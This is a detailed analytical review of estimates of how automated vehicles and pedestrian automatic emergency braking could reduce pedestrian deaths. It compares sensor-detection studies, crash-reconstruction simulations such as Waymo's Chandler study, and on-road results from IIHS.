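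The most generous assumption may be that the vehicle could always avoid the death once it had detected the pedestrian. The estimate sets aside only 130 deaths, under 3%, which implies that nearly all the others were physically avoidable. County averages from a separate analysis in the same slides, by Meng Zhang, Asad Khattak and Elizabeth Shay, imply that pedestrians ran or darted into the road in about 1,110 of 12,217 fatal crashes in 2013–2015, or 9%. Many of those pedestrians were probably in plain view beforehand, so 9% is too high for the unavoidable share, but the comparison suggests that 3% may be too low. Haus (2021), in a dissertation on automatic braking, found that even an idealized system could not avoid every crash with a pedestrian or cyclist, partly because a car needs time and distance to stop.

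The calculation could understate the benefit because it counts every undetected pedestrian as dead. A car that kept to the speed limit might hit some of them slowly enough for them to survive.

### From "could detect" to "would reduce"

Later papers often cite the study without these conditions. Takaguchi and colleagues, whose survey of attitudes to driverless cars appeared in the previous section, cite it as a US study that "estimated up to 90% reduction" in pedestrian crashes. The original figure is for deaths, and 90% is the bottom of the range for the best sensor set. More importantly, they present an upper limit on what perfect vehicles could do as an estimate of what driverless cars will do. They use it as evidence that driverless cars are believed to make roads safer, without mentioning the sensors or the assumption that every vehicle is automated.

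Morris and colleagues quote the same range more carefully, as the share of fatal collisions in which sensors could detect the pedestrian in advance. They add that even a full set of sensors depends on software to interpret the data and enough computing power to do so quickly.

Combs and colleagues had only coded entries such as "dark" and "rain", with no vehicle paths or sight lines. They sorted the deaths by those entries and did not reconstruct any crash. *Automated Vehicles and Pedestrian Safety*, a short official summary from the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center (PBIC), overstates the method by describing the study as one that "virtually reconstructs scenarios".

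### Where the sensor rules now look too harsh

The evidence for the rules was fairly thin in 2018, and newer evidence allows a better test of them. For the limits of cameras, the researchers cited an article on the website CleanTechnica and PBIC's *Discussion Guide for Automated and Connected Vehicles, Pedestrians, and Bicyclists*, which Sandt co-wrote. For radar, one of their two sources was a 2011 talk at a symposium on traffic signals.

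The most important assumption is that a camera detects nobody between dusk and dawn. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight published camera detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. On average, the detectors missed 19% of adults by day and 38% at night. The differences between detectors were larger than the average difference between day and night. Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, missed 5% of adults by day and 7% at night, while PRNet, a detector designed for pedestrians, missed 35% and 73%.

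Putting these miss rates in place of the darkness rule changes the camera's score enormously. With 24% of the deaths in daylight and 76% in the dark, and ignoring weather, the calculation for Cascade R-CNN is:

(0.24 × 0.955 + 0.76 × 0.932) × 4,643 ÷ 4,773 = 91%

The same calculation gives 35% for PRNet and 65% for the average of the eight. Estimates for different software using the same camera therefore cover most of the range that Combs and colleagues found between different sets of sensors.

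None of these three percentages is a forecast of lives saved. Li and colleagues tested only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, and the images came from cities, where street lamps are common. A moving car takes many images per second, so it may detect a pedestrian it missed in one image, but a person in dark clothes may be hard to detect in all of them.

Detecting pedestrians is harder for cameras on unlit roads, where 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes happened in 2020, according to the IIHS figures in the first section. If cameras failed completely there but worked on lit roads at night, a camera-only car could have detected up to 62% of the victims, minus those in bad weather. That is well over twice the 23% under the original darkness rule. The rule is too pessimistic about cameras on lit streets, but may still be about right for some unlit ones.

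The rule was more reasonable for the cars on sale when the paper came out. AAA's *Pedestrian Detection Research Fact Sheet* (2019) warned that the systems then available might not work as intended at night. In AAA's track tests of automatic braking, the share of night-time collisions avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. Many such systems combine a camera with radar, so cameras alone don't account for the improvement. AAA's Brannon told Streetsblog (2025) that carmakers have become good at passing standard tests, but that performance drops outside them.

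Rain affected some camera-based detectors much more than others. In tests by Li and colleagues, the four detectors specialized for pedestrians had miss rates for adults at least 20 percentage points higher in rain than in dry weather. The general-purpose detectors' miss rates hardly changed, and Cascade R-CNN missed between 4% and 5% of adults in both conditions. On the American images, however, its miss rate for light-skinned pedestrians rose from 4% to 16% in rain. A rule that a camera detects nobody in the rain is therefore too harsh.

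Lidar can still improve detection in bad weather, although Combs and colleagues assumed it was useless in fog and precipitation. *RAF* (2026) compared detection systems using average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. In bad weather, adding lidar to one system with a camera and radar raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4.

Bad weather still seriously impairs lidar. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) tested groups of vehicles that share their sensor data in bad weather. The best system with lidar alone scored 38.3, against 64.7 for the best combination of lidar and radar. These scores are not specific to pedestrians. *SAMFusion* (2025) found that systems combining a camera and lidar performed significantly worse in snow and fog than in clear conditions. The old rule overstates this loss by treating it as total.

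### Where they look too lenient

The calculation assumes that radar detects any moving pedestrian in any weather. *DinoRADE* (2026) supports the assumption about weather, reporting that radar performs about equally well in all conditions, while cameras and lidar degrade substantially. But *RADE-Net* (2026), a radar-only detector, performed poorly on pedestrians and cyclists, even though it surpassed lidar in almost every kind of bad weather. The main reasons were that people reflect little of the signal, larger objects nearby can hide them in the radar image, and the training data contained few of them.

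The figure of 90% or more depends on radar helping to detect pedestrians. If radar added nothing, the figure for the best sensor set would fall to the 70–89% for camera and lidar. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since radar can support a weak detection by another sensor even when it could not identify a person by itself.

*DinoRADE* found strong pedestrian detection in fog and sleet, but attributed it to simple scenes that were well represented in both the training and test data. A detector that finds one person on an empty foggy road may do worse when the road is busy.

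Combining sensors is also harder than the calculation assumes. The calculation treats one working sensor as enough, so an extra sensor can only help, but in practice the software has to decide which sensor to rely on. *RAF* found that adding a camera to lidar and radar consistently improved detection in normal weather, but in bad weather it sometimes improved and sometimes worsened the result, because the software took in noise from the obscured images. *RAF* also proposes a method that makes the combined system less susceptible to corrupted images. Combining sensors can bring large gains if the software weighs each sensor well. *SAMFusion* outperformed earlier methods at detecting pedestrians 50 to 80 meters away by up to 35% in daylight and 17% at night.

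The most lenient assumption is that a camera is fully effective in dry daylight. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed between 5% and 35% of adults by day. Combs knew about this problem and, in her 2018 talk, cited a comparison with a standard set of test videos in which, according to the record of the talk, the software of the time was only a tenth as accurate at recognizing pedestrians. The calculation still assumes perfect interpretation because its purpose was to find a limit.

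The share of pedestrians a car misses also depends on a threshold its designers set. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the car ignores those that score below the threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight camera detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the share missed by Cascade R-CNN from 1% to 11%, and by the small version of YOLOv12, a fast general-purpose detector, from 6% to 62%. A low threshold misses fewer people but produces more false alarms, and braking for false alarms is also hazardous. These are published research models, and the software in commercial robotaxis may do much better.

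### Whom the detectors miss

The miss rate depends on a pedestrian's pose and on which parts of the body are hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a joint of the lower body, such as a knee or ankle, raised the miss rate by an average of 21 percentage points, while hiding part of the head raised it by only 5. This is a problem for people stepping out from behind parked cars, whose legs are hidden while their heads and shoulders are visible. The miss rate was also 7 points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in a walking pose. People seen from the side, as they are when crossing a car's path, were harder to detect than people seen from the front or back.

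The eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed 44% of children on average, compared with 24% of adults, and at night they missed 63% of children. Even Cascade R-CNN missed 27% of children and 5% of adults. The researchers suggest that the gap is largely because children take up less of the image. Only 330 of the 4,773 deaths in the slides, about 7%, were of minors, so a higher miss rate for children would lower the overall estimate by only a percentage point or two, but it would greatly reduce the benefit to children.

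The detectors missed men and women about equally often during the day. At night they missed 37% of women and 33% of men, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors.

Studies disagree on whether pedestrian detectors perform worse on darker-skinned people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Li and colleagues found almost no overall difference, with average miss rates of 30% for both groups. All four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often, and the difference was statistically significant for three. Li and colleagues' results deserve limited confidence for night driving because the skin-tone labels came from a single American image set, which, judging by the reported percentages, contained only about 119 dark-skinned pedestrians at night.

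Clothing that helps human drivers notice pedestrians at night can hinder automatic brakes. IIHS tested the brakes of three 2023 models, the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, with pedestrian dummies in different clothes. Reflective strips hindered some of the systems, according to Automotive Dive. In 2025, AAA tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside workers wear. Its effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, AASHTO Journal reports.

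Combs and colleagues did not account for pedestrians' clothing. Zhang, Khattak and Shay's county averages imply that dark clothing or a lack of lights was a recorded factor in about 10% of the fatal crashes they studied.

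## Estimates from replaying real crashes in simulation

A car that detects a pedestrian may still hit them. Combs and colleagues' sensor study left out this possibility, but counterfactual simulation accounts for it. Researchers reconstruct a real crash in software, replace the driver, and rerun the scenario to see whether the car still crashes.

*Benefit Estimation Model for Pedestrian Auto Brake Functionality* uses German crash records from 1999 to 2007 to study automatic braking, and it follows the usual steps. The researchers take the speeds from crash investigations, define what the system can do, and calculate how fast the car would still be going when it reached the pedestrian. They then convert that impact speed into a risk of injury.

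When researchers simulate automatic braking, they can keep the car's original approach to the crash, because a person drives until the last moment. An automated driving system would have been driving all along, perhaps more slowly than the person did, so researchers have to simulate the approach too.

### Speed, reaction time and the risk of death

A car keeps going at full speed until its brakes come on, which gives the formula:

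**stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration)**

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 20 meters ahead and stays in the car's path. An automated car reacts in 0.5 seconds and a human driver in 1.5 seconds, and both then brake at 7 m/s², or about 0.7 g. These reaction times are illustrative, because real ones depend on the situation.

If the stopping distance is longer than 20 meters, the car hits the pedestrian at a speed of √(*v*² − 2*a*(20 − *vt*)), where *v* is the initial speed in meters per second, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. If *vt* is more than 20 meters, the car reaches the pedestrian before the driver brakes.

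The risk of death comes from Monfort and Mueller's curve. The following formula closely matches their published points:

**risk of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.2 × (impact speed in mph − 42.3)))**

| Initial speed | Driver | Stopping distance | Impact speed | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Automated | 14.5 m | No impact | 0% |
| 25 mph | Human | 26 m | 20 mph | 1% |
| 45 mph | Automated | 39 m | 36 mph | 24% |
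| 45 mph | Human | 59 m | 45 mph | 63% |

At 25 mph the automated car prevents the crash, but the human driver would probably not have killed the pedestrian either. At 45 mph, although neither can stop in time, the automated car's faster reaction cuts the risk of death from 63% to 24%.

In this example, driving 10 mph slower reduces the risk of death slightly more than reacting one second sooner. A human driver doing 35 mph instead of 45 would still hit the pedestrian without braking, but the risk of death would be 19%. An automated car doing 35 mph would hit the pedestrian at 19 mph, with a risk of about 1%.

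Speed has such a large effect because it lengthens both the distance a car travels before braking and the braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. A slower car also gives the pedestrian more time to get out of the way. A car covers the 20 meters in 1.8 seconds at 25 mph, but in one second at 45 mph.

The choice of risk curve matters most at low speeds. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, used 422 cases from six American cities between 1994 and 1998. His curve reaches a 10% risk of death at 23 mph, while Monfort and Mueller's reaches it at 31 mph, but both reach 50% at 42 mph. On Tefft's curve, the human driver's 20 mph impact has a risk of death of about 7% instead of 1%, so the automated car's quick reaction at 25 mph looks several times more valuable.

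Monfort and Mueller had expected the two curves to differ more, because taller vehicles have become much more common in the United States and should have made crashes deadlier. In their data, the estimated risk of death rose from 2.7% at the hood height of a typical car to 12% at that of a typical pickup, but the difference was not statistically significant. Risk also depends on age. According to Tefft, a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph has about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph.

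Even when the risk of death is low, the risk of serious injury can be considerable. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, a pedestrian hit at 20 mph has a nearly one in five risk of serious injury. IIHS's news release about the curve, *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, suggests that even a 25 mph limit may be too high in busy city centers.

### Waymo's reconstructions in Chandler

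Waymo applied the method to its own Level 4 system in Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb where its robotaxis carry passengers. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) identified all 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017. Waymo obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one because the road had since changed.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the remaining 91 crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, in some cases, the cars' data recorders. Its staff did not know that the work was for Waymo or that anyone would use it to test an automated system. In 17 of the crashes, a vehicle hit a pedestrian.

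The researchers replaced only the drivers of cars and other light vehicles, on mapped roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less. That left 72 crashes. They replaced one driver at a time, which produced 91 simulations, including 16 of pedestrian crashes.

Scanlon and colleagues had to avoid giving the system credit for lucky timing. If the original driver had been speeding, a simulated car that kept to the limit would arrive a little later and might miss the pedestrian without reacting at all. The researchers therefore adjusted the car's starting position so that the two would still collide if the car ignored the other road user. They started the car far enough back that the other person was out of sensor range, then let the system drive normally. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

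In the study, the initiator is whoever made the first unexpected move that led to the crash, and the responder is whoever had to react to it. These labels don't assign legal fault.

| Whom the system replaced | All simulations | Pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Avoided 52 of 52 | Avoided 6 of 6 |
| Responder | Avoided 32 of 39, made 4 less severe, left 3 unchanged | Avoided 10 of 10 |

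In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of the simulated car. In the four less severe ones, another vehicle turned left across the car's path.

The six pedestrian cases in the initiator results add little to what researchers can learn by counting driver errors, because the simulated car avoided these crashes by doing what any working system should do. Two of the original drivers had drifted out of their lane, two had failed to yield, one had run a red light, and one had sped forward while a skateboarder was holding on to the back of the vehicle. The simulated car stayed in its lane, obeyed the rules, and waited for the skateboarder to let go or move away.

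The ten responder cases are a harder test because the pedestrian made the unexpected move. In nine of them, someone crossed in front of the car without the right of way, either outside a crosswalk or while the car had a green light. In the tenth, someone was jogging in a traffic lane on a 45 mph road. An estimate based on counting driver errors could easily have classed these as deaths an automated system could not prevent, but Waymo's system avoided all ten in the simulations.

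Even so, there are few cases. If the 16 pedestrian crashes were a random sample of similar crashes, success in all 16 would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 79% (the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval). For the ten responder cases alone, the lower limit is 69%.

### Comparison with an attentive human driver

The Chandler study compared Waymo's system with people who had been in fatal crashes, many of whom police had recorded as impaired. In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used a stricter comparison in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They simulated a human driver, called NIEON, who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, a standard no real driver meets all the time.

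NIEON's reaction time depends on the situation. Waymo's researchers assume that drivers start with an expectation, such as that an oncoming car will wait before turning, and respond once they have seen enough evidence against it. They used recordings of real driving to estimate how long this takes in different situations. After reacting, the simulated driver brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², reaching full force in a little under 0.3 seconds, and may also swerve.

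The comparison covered the 36 responder simulations in which Waymo's system had some chance of avoiding the crash. In 20 of them, the system avoided it by driving cautiously, for example by slowing early, without urgent braking or steering. The comparison with NIEON depends on the other 16.

Waymo's system avoided 12 of those 16 crashes, and NIEON avoided 10. The system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON by 84%. Every crash that either failed to avoid involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path. In three of its six collisions, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

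Waymo's system and an attentive human both avoided every pedestrian crash, so the study found no advantage for the system. The system may do better in harder cases, but these were too easy to show a difference.

NIEON also had a considerable advantage in the simulations. It took over only when urgent action became necessary, so it started at the Waymo car's speed, after any slowing the system had already done. A real attentive driver might have arrived faster. Scanlon and colleagues say that they compared only the emergency response and did not test whether the system avoids emergencies better than people do.

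In the Chandler simulations, the benefit to pedestrians seems to come more from steady attention, sobriety and cautious driving than from reacting faster than a human could. Human drivers could in principle drive this way too, but they don't do so reliably.

### An independent review of 523 crashes

In 2017, Detwiller and Gabler of Virginia Tech studied a much larger set of pedestrian crashes in *Potential Reduction in Pedestrian Collisions with an Autonomous Vehicle*. Their 523 cases came from the federal investigations that Tefft had used for his risk curve. They had no access to any company's software, so they wrote rules for an ideal automated car and judged from each case file whether a car following those rules would have avoided the crash.

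The first set of rules required the car to obey traffic law and drive competently. It had to keep to the speed limit, yield when it should and never turn into traffic without a clear view. Under these rules, the car avoided 209 crashes, or 40%.

The second set of rules made the car drive cautiously where a pedestrian might step out, such as near parked cars or children, or when someone was walking steadily toward the road. Adding these rules avoided another 287 crashes and brought the share avoided to 95%. In 24 of the remaining 27 crashes, the pedestrian was visible for at least a second, which Detwiller and Gabler considered long enough for automatic braking. They could not evaluate two others.

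In the last case, a woman ran out of the vegetation on a median strip 0.375 seconds before the impact. None of the rules would have required the car to slow down, and there was no time to brake.

The estimate rises from 40% to 95% because Detwiller and Gabler counted a crash as avoided if one of the caution rules applied. They did not specify how much the car would slow down or calculate whether it would then stop in time. A car passing a row of parked cars at 20 mph would avoid many more crashes than one at 30 mph, though both might count as cautious. Slowing for every parked vehicle would also involve the trade-off between safety and traffic flow that Utriainen and Pöllänen described.

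The one-second threshold is also generous at high speed. In the example above, the automated car at 45 mph had almost exactly one second of warning and still hit the pedestrian at 36 mph.

Detwiller and Gabler assumed perfect sensors in all weather, although 40% of the crashes happened in poor visibility. They had scene photographs for only a few cases and could not check whether something had blocked the view. They expected that allowing for these problems would lower their estimate.

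Their 95% is a share of crashes, most of which the pedestrians survived. In Tefft's analysis of the same investigations, only about 13% of the pedestrians died, so the percentage for deaths could be higher or lower.

### How far the simulated results carry over

The Chandler study ran real software in simulations of a small number of fatal crashes in one city, while Detwiller and Gabler applied hypothetical rules to hundreds of mostly nonfatal crashes in six cities. Neither study estimates how many pedestrian deaths would be prevented nationally.

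The Chandler simulations tested Waymo's system in favorable conditions, because the roads were dry in every crash for which police had recorded road conditions, and the 45 mph cutoff excluded freeways and the fastest arterials. In the three-factor formula, Waymo's perfect score estimates effectiveness only within that operating domain, not in snow or heavy rain or on interstates, where the system did not drive. The score also doesn't cover every pedestrian death in Chandler, because the researchers excluded one of the 17 reconstructed pedestrian crashes and had no records for 15 of the city's fatal crashes.

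However, Maricopa County, which includes Chandler, is regularly among the counties with the highest pedestrian death rates, according to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), a public summary of the study. Using every fatal crash in one city also means researchers don't have to guess which crashes resemble those in the system's domain, as they would with a national sample.

A more serious objection is that Waymo tested its own software in its own simulator. Hiring an outside firm made the reconstructions more trustworthy, but nobody outside the company reran the simulations. Scanlon and colleagues warn that engineers who judge the system only on these crashes could tune it too closely to them.

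Independent testing of another system gave a very different result. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a University of Michigan study, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulated traffic modeled on real driving. The researchers made dangerous situations more frequent and weighted the results to correct for this.

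The system failed at least six of 14 basic driving scenarios and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. These results are not evidence about Waymo's software, but they mean the Chandler result cannot be treated as the effectiveness of "Level 4" in general.

The Chandler simulations also assumed that no component failed. Waymo modeled the range, field of view and delays of its sensors, but only at their average performance. A detector that usually spots a person in dark clothes but occasionally misses one would therefore never miss in the simulations. Waymo uses other methods to look for faults and for new kinds of crashes that its system might cause, since records of human drivers' crashes don't include them.

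Leaving out other traffic is a particular problem when reconstructing pedestrian crashes. The simulated streets included trees, poles and buildings, but the police records seldom showed where other vehicles had been. If a van had hidden the pedestrian from the original driver and the reconstruction omitted the van, the simulated car would detect the pedestrian too early.

Herbers, Doerzaph and Stowe (2024), in *The Impact of Line-of-Sight and Connected Vehicle Technology*, focused on blocked views. Their data came from cars that had recorded video, speed and position during ordinary driving, so they could locate both the vehicles and the objects blocking the view. They analyzed 68 crashes and near-crashes, mainly between vehicles, and assumed that a sensor detects another road user only when nothing blocks the straight line between them.

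Herbers and colleagues found that cars exchanging their positions by radio could react earlier and brake more gently than cars relying on sensors alone. This exchange would do little to protect a pedestrian hidden behind a van unless the pedestrian carried a transmitter, or another car or a roadside sensor detected them and sent a warning. The researchers also left out events where heavy rain or poor light spoiled the video, so their sample provides little evidence about the dark conditions in which most pedestrians die.

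Errors in the reconstructed distances can also change the outcome. In the 45 mph example, moving the pedestrian from 20 to 30 meters ahead of the automated car lowers its impact speed from 36 to 25 mph and the risk of death from 24% to 3%. Police measurements and witness statements may well be off by that much. Scanlon and colleagues simulated only one version of each crash, except where they varied uncertain traffic-light timings. They suggest that future studies simulate many plausible versions.

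### Pedestrians who react

In the Chandler simulations, the other road user never responded to Waymo's car. A pedestrian kept walking along the reconstructed path even if the car slowed, stopped or swerved. Scanlon and colleagues consider this assumption conservative, because people usually try to avoid an imminent collision.

Assuming that pedestrians would move as they did in the real crash is probably conservative in most cases, but their reactions to the car can also make a crash more likely. A pedestrian who sees a car approaching may freeze, turn back or start to run. If the car has steered to pass behind someone who is crossing, a step backward could put that person in its new path. A car that slows early may also encourage someone to step out who would otherwise have waited.

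More realistic simulated pedestrians would help test such cases. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained one by trial and error in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Every 0.3 seconds, the simulated pedestrian chooses whether to stop, walk, run or step back. It judges distances imperfectly, and its legs respond after a delay of about a third of a second. The training rewarded it for reaching the other side and penalized it for collisions, near misses, lost time and unnecessary effort.

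Through training, the simulated pedestrian developed several human crossing habits that the researchers had not programmed. It hesitated more in dense traffic, accepted smaller gaps after a long wait, and sometimes started to cross and then retreated.

In the same kind of simulated traffic, vehicles hit this pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 attempts and the simulator's standard pedestrian in 23.3% of 2,000 attempts. Both rates are far higher than in real life, partly because the researchers had set vehicles not to yield to pedestrians. But the threefold difference came entirely from the pedestrian's behavior, so a simulated crash rate for an automated car could depend as much on the pedestrian model as on the car.

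Wang and colleagues' model can't yet replace the unresponsive pedestrians in simulations of the Chandler crashes. It covers only marked crosswalks and doesn't account for traffic signals, but nine of the ten Chandler pedestrians who made the unexpected move were crossing outside a crosswalk or against the signal. It also doesn't represent drunk pedestrians, who are involved in many fatal crashes.

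## Automatic braking: forecasts checked against results

Researchers used crash counts and simulations to forecast what pedestrian automatic emergency braking would achieve. Carmakers then fitted it to millions of cars, so comparing the forecasts with what happened on the road is a way to check this kind of research.

The system monitors the road ahead with cameras, radar or both. When it calculates that the car is about to hit someone, it warns the driver. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, it brakes if the driver does nothing and adds force if the driver brakes too gently.

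SAE counts automatic emergency braking as Level 0 because the system acts only for a moment. That also limits what it can achieve, because it brakes only once the danger is acute. In the Chandler simulations, by contrast, Waymo's system avoided many crashes by driving cautiously beforehand.

### Four forecasts

In *Primary Pedestrian Crash Scenarios*, IIHS researchers Jermakian and Zuby (2011) began by counting target crashes. They included American crashes from 2005 to 2009 in which the front of a passenger vehicle hit a pedestrian and no other vehicle was involved. Nearly all of them fell into three situations: someone crossing ahead of the vehicle, someone walking along the road, and someone crossing as the vehicle turned.

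Together the three situations accounted for 65% of the pedestrians hit in single-vehicle crashes and 58% of those killed. Those deaths were 53% of all pedestrian deaths in those years (12,124 of 22,892), a total that includes crashes with several vehicles. Both percentages for deaths are upper bounds, since they assume that the brakes work every time. Jermakian and Zuby warned that about three-quarters of the deaths in the three situations happened outside daylight, so a system that worked only by day could have affected at most about 13% of all pedestrian deaths.

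*Benefit Estimation Model for Pedestrian Auto Brake Functionality*, the German crash study mentioned in the previous section, estimated the effectiveness of automatic braking by running its cases through Volvo's traffic simulator. In the simulation, the brakes avoided 30% of the collisions and cut deaths by 24% among pedestrians hit by the front of a car, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary (2017). For 14 European Union countries with 3,500 pedestrian deaths a year, the study estimated that equipping every car with the system would save about 400 lives a year, or 11% of the deaths. This share is smaller than 24% because many pedestrians die in other kinds of crash.

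The Volpe Center, a federal transportation research center, based its forecast on cars already on sale. Yanagisawa, Swanson and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of Potential Safety Benefits for Pedestrian Crash Avoidance/Mitigation Systems*, measured the braking of three production models on a test track. They then applied that performance to simulated versions of crashes from 2011 and 2012, using the formula:

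**crashes prevented per year = target crashes per year × effectiveness**

According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the Volpe report (2017), a simulation estimated that automatic braking could prevent up to 5,000 crashes and 810 fatal crashes a year. Those figures are 8% of all crashes and 24% of fatal crashes in which a light vehicle's first impact was with a pedestrian. The simulation put effectiveness at 77.6%.

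The gap between 77.6% and 24% comes from the choice of target crashes. In a conference paper of the same title, Yanagisawa, Azeredo and colleagues start from 3,337 fatal crashes a year. In 2,193 of them, the front of the vehicle hit the pedestrian and the driver took no avoiding action. The two situations the researchers simulated, both with the vehicle going straight, account for 2,016. Preventing 810 crashes at 77.6% effectiveness implies a target of only about 1,040. Darkness probably explains the drop from 2,016, because IIHS describes the result as applying to daylight and other lit conditions.

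The highest forecast is the 84% to 87% that Haus and colleagues published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2019. Their best system starts braking 1.5 seconds before the collision, with no delay. Suppose a car is *T* seconds from impact, its brakes take *d* seconds to respond, and it then slows at a rate *a*. Its braking distance must fit into the distance that remains, which gives:

**highest speed from which it can stop = 2 × *a* × (*T* − *d*)**

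Braking at 7 m/s², the ideal system can stop from 47 mph if it sees the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before it would hit them. Either a half-second delay before braking or seeing the pedestrian half a second later lowers that speed to 31 mph. Haus (2021), in *Effectiveness of Automatic Emergency Braking for Protection of Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, found that most pedestrians were visible for at least one second before the crash, which is not always enough for a system that needs 1.5 seconds.

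| Forecast | Assumption about the brakes | Fall in deaths | Deaths it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jermakian and Zuby | They succeed in every target crash | Up to 58% | Single-vehicle pedestrian crashes |
| *Benefit Estimation Model* | They perform as modeled in Volvo's simulator | 24% | Pedestrians hit by the front of a car |
| Yanagisawa and colleagues | They perform as three real cars did on a track | Up to 24% (fatal crashes) | Crashes in which a light vehicle first hits a pedestrian |
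| Haus and colleagues | They start 1.5 seconds before impact, without delay | 84–87% (risk of death) | The study's target crashes |

### What happened on the road

The broadest check is the IIHS study that is the source of the 25% to 27% reduction given in the first section. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) compared cars of the same model and year with and without the system, which was then optional. Police in 18 states recorded 1,483 pedestrian crashes involving these cars between 2017 and 2020.

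Cars with the system had 24.0 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, 42% fewer than the 41.6 for cars without it. Adjusting for the model, the state, the year, the headlights and the driver's age and sex reduced the difference to 27%. So a good part of the raw gap came from which cars had the system and who drove them. Some of the remaining 27% may also come from the drivers, if people who choose safety equipment drive more carefully.

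Cicchino's second method compared pedestrian crashes with crashes in which another vehicle hit the same car from behind. Pedestrian detection should have little effect on those rear-end crashes, so they roughly measure how much and where people drive. This comparison gave a 25% reduction in pedestrian crashes. If sudden automatic braking causes some rear-end crashes, the method slightly overstates the benefit, but its result is close to that of the first method.

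One method estimated a 21% reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured a pedestrian, and the other estimated 3%. Neither result was statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 43% fewer such crashes to 9% more for the first method, and from 40% fewer to 56% more for the second. Both intervals are compatible with a true reduction of 24%, which Volpe forecast for fatal crashes, but the 84% estimated by Haus and colleagues is far outside them. This doesn't refute their estimate, which was for an ideal system, but it does show that the cars of 2017 to 2020 fell far short of one. There were too few deaths to estimate the effect on deaths alone.

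Cicchino also used the second method to separate the crashes by light, speed limit and maneuver. The first section gave the results by light, but their confidence intervals also matter.

| Condition | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | −33% | −56% to +1% |
| Dark without street lighting | +32% | −25% to +133% |
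| Speed limit 25 mph or less | −32% | −55% to +2% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph | −34% | −54% to −5% |
| Speed limit 40–45 mph | −22% | −45% to +19% |
| Speed limit 50 mph or more | +32% | −30% to +150% |
| Not turning | −34% | −49% to −13% |
| Turning | +10% | −29% to +68% |

The increases are well within the range of chance, so they are not evidence that automatic braking makes unlit roads more dangerous. But Cicchino found no benefit on unlit roads, on the fastest roads or in turns.

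When she excluded all three of those conditions, the system performed much better, with 45% to 49% fewer pedestrian crashes and 44% to 52% fewer serious or fatal ones. However, 48% of American pedestrian deaths in 2019 happened on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or both. If the brakes prevent 44% to 52% of the remaining deaths and none of the others, they prevent 23% to 27% of all pedestrian deaths. This calculation is generous because it applies the same reduction to deaths as to serious injuries and ignores trucks and turning vehicles. Even so, the range includes Volpe's estimate of 24%.

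Volpe predicted a reduction of up to 8% in crashes of all severities, but Cicchino measured a reduction of 25% to 27%. One likely reason for the difference is that Volpe excluded every crash in which the driver had tried to brake or swerve, although real systems can help in those crashes by adding braking force. The cars in Cicchino's study were also several years newer than those Volpe tested.

Results from studies of single carmakers vary more. Subarus with the system had 35% fewer insurance claims of the kind that usually follow a pedestrian crash. General Motors cars with it had 14% fewer pedestrian crashes and Toyotas 16% fewer, but neither result was statistically significant. Volvos in Sweden had 21% fewer claims, but that figure is based on a small number of crashes.

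### Track tests, by day and by night

Track tests show more directly when automatic braking fails. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) reports tests of four 2019 models: the Chevrolet Malibu, Honda Accord, Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry. With an adult dummy crossing in daylight, the cars avoided 40% of collisions at 20 mph. At 30 mph, only one car avoided any collisions, and it did so in two of its five runs. When a child-sized dummy darted out from between parked cars, the test cars hit it 89% of the time at 20 mph.

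In AAA's test, none of the four cars slowed for an adult crossing just after a right turn. Yanagisawa and colleagues summarize an earlier test in which a carmaker reported avoiding 84% of collisions in turns. AAA's result is closer to what Cicchino found on the road.

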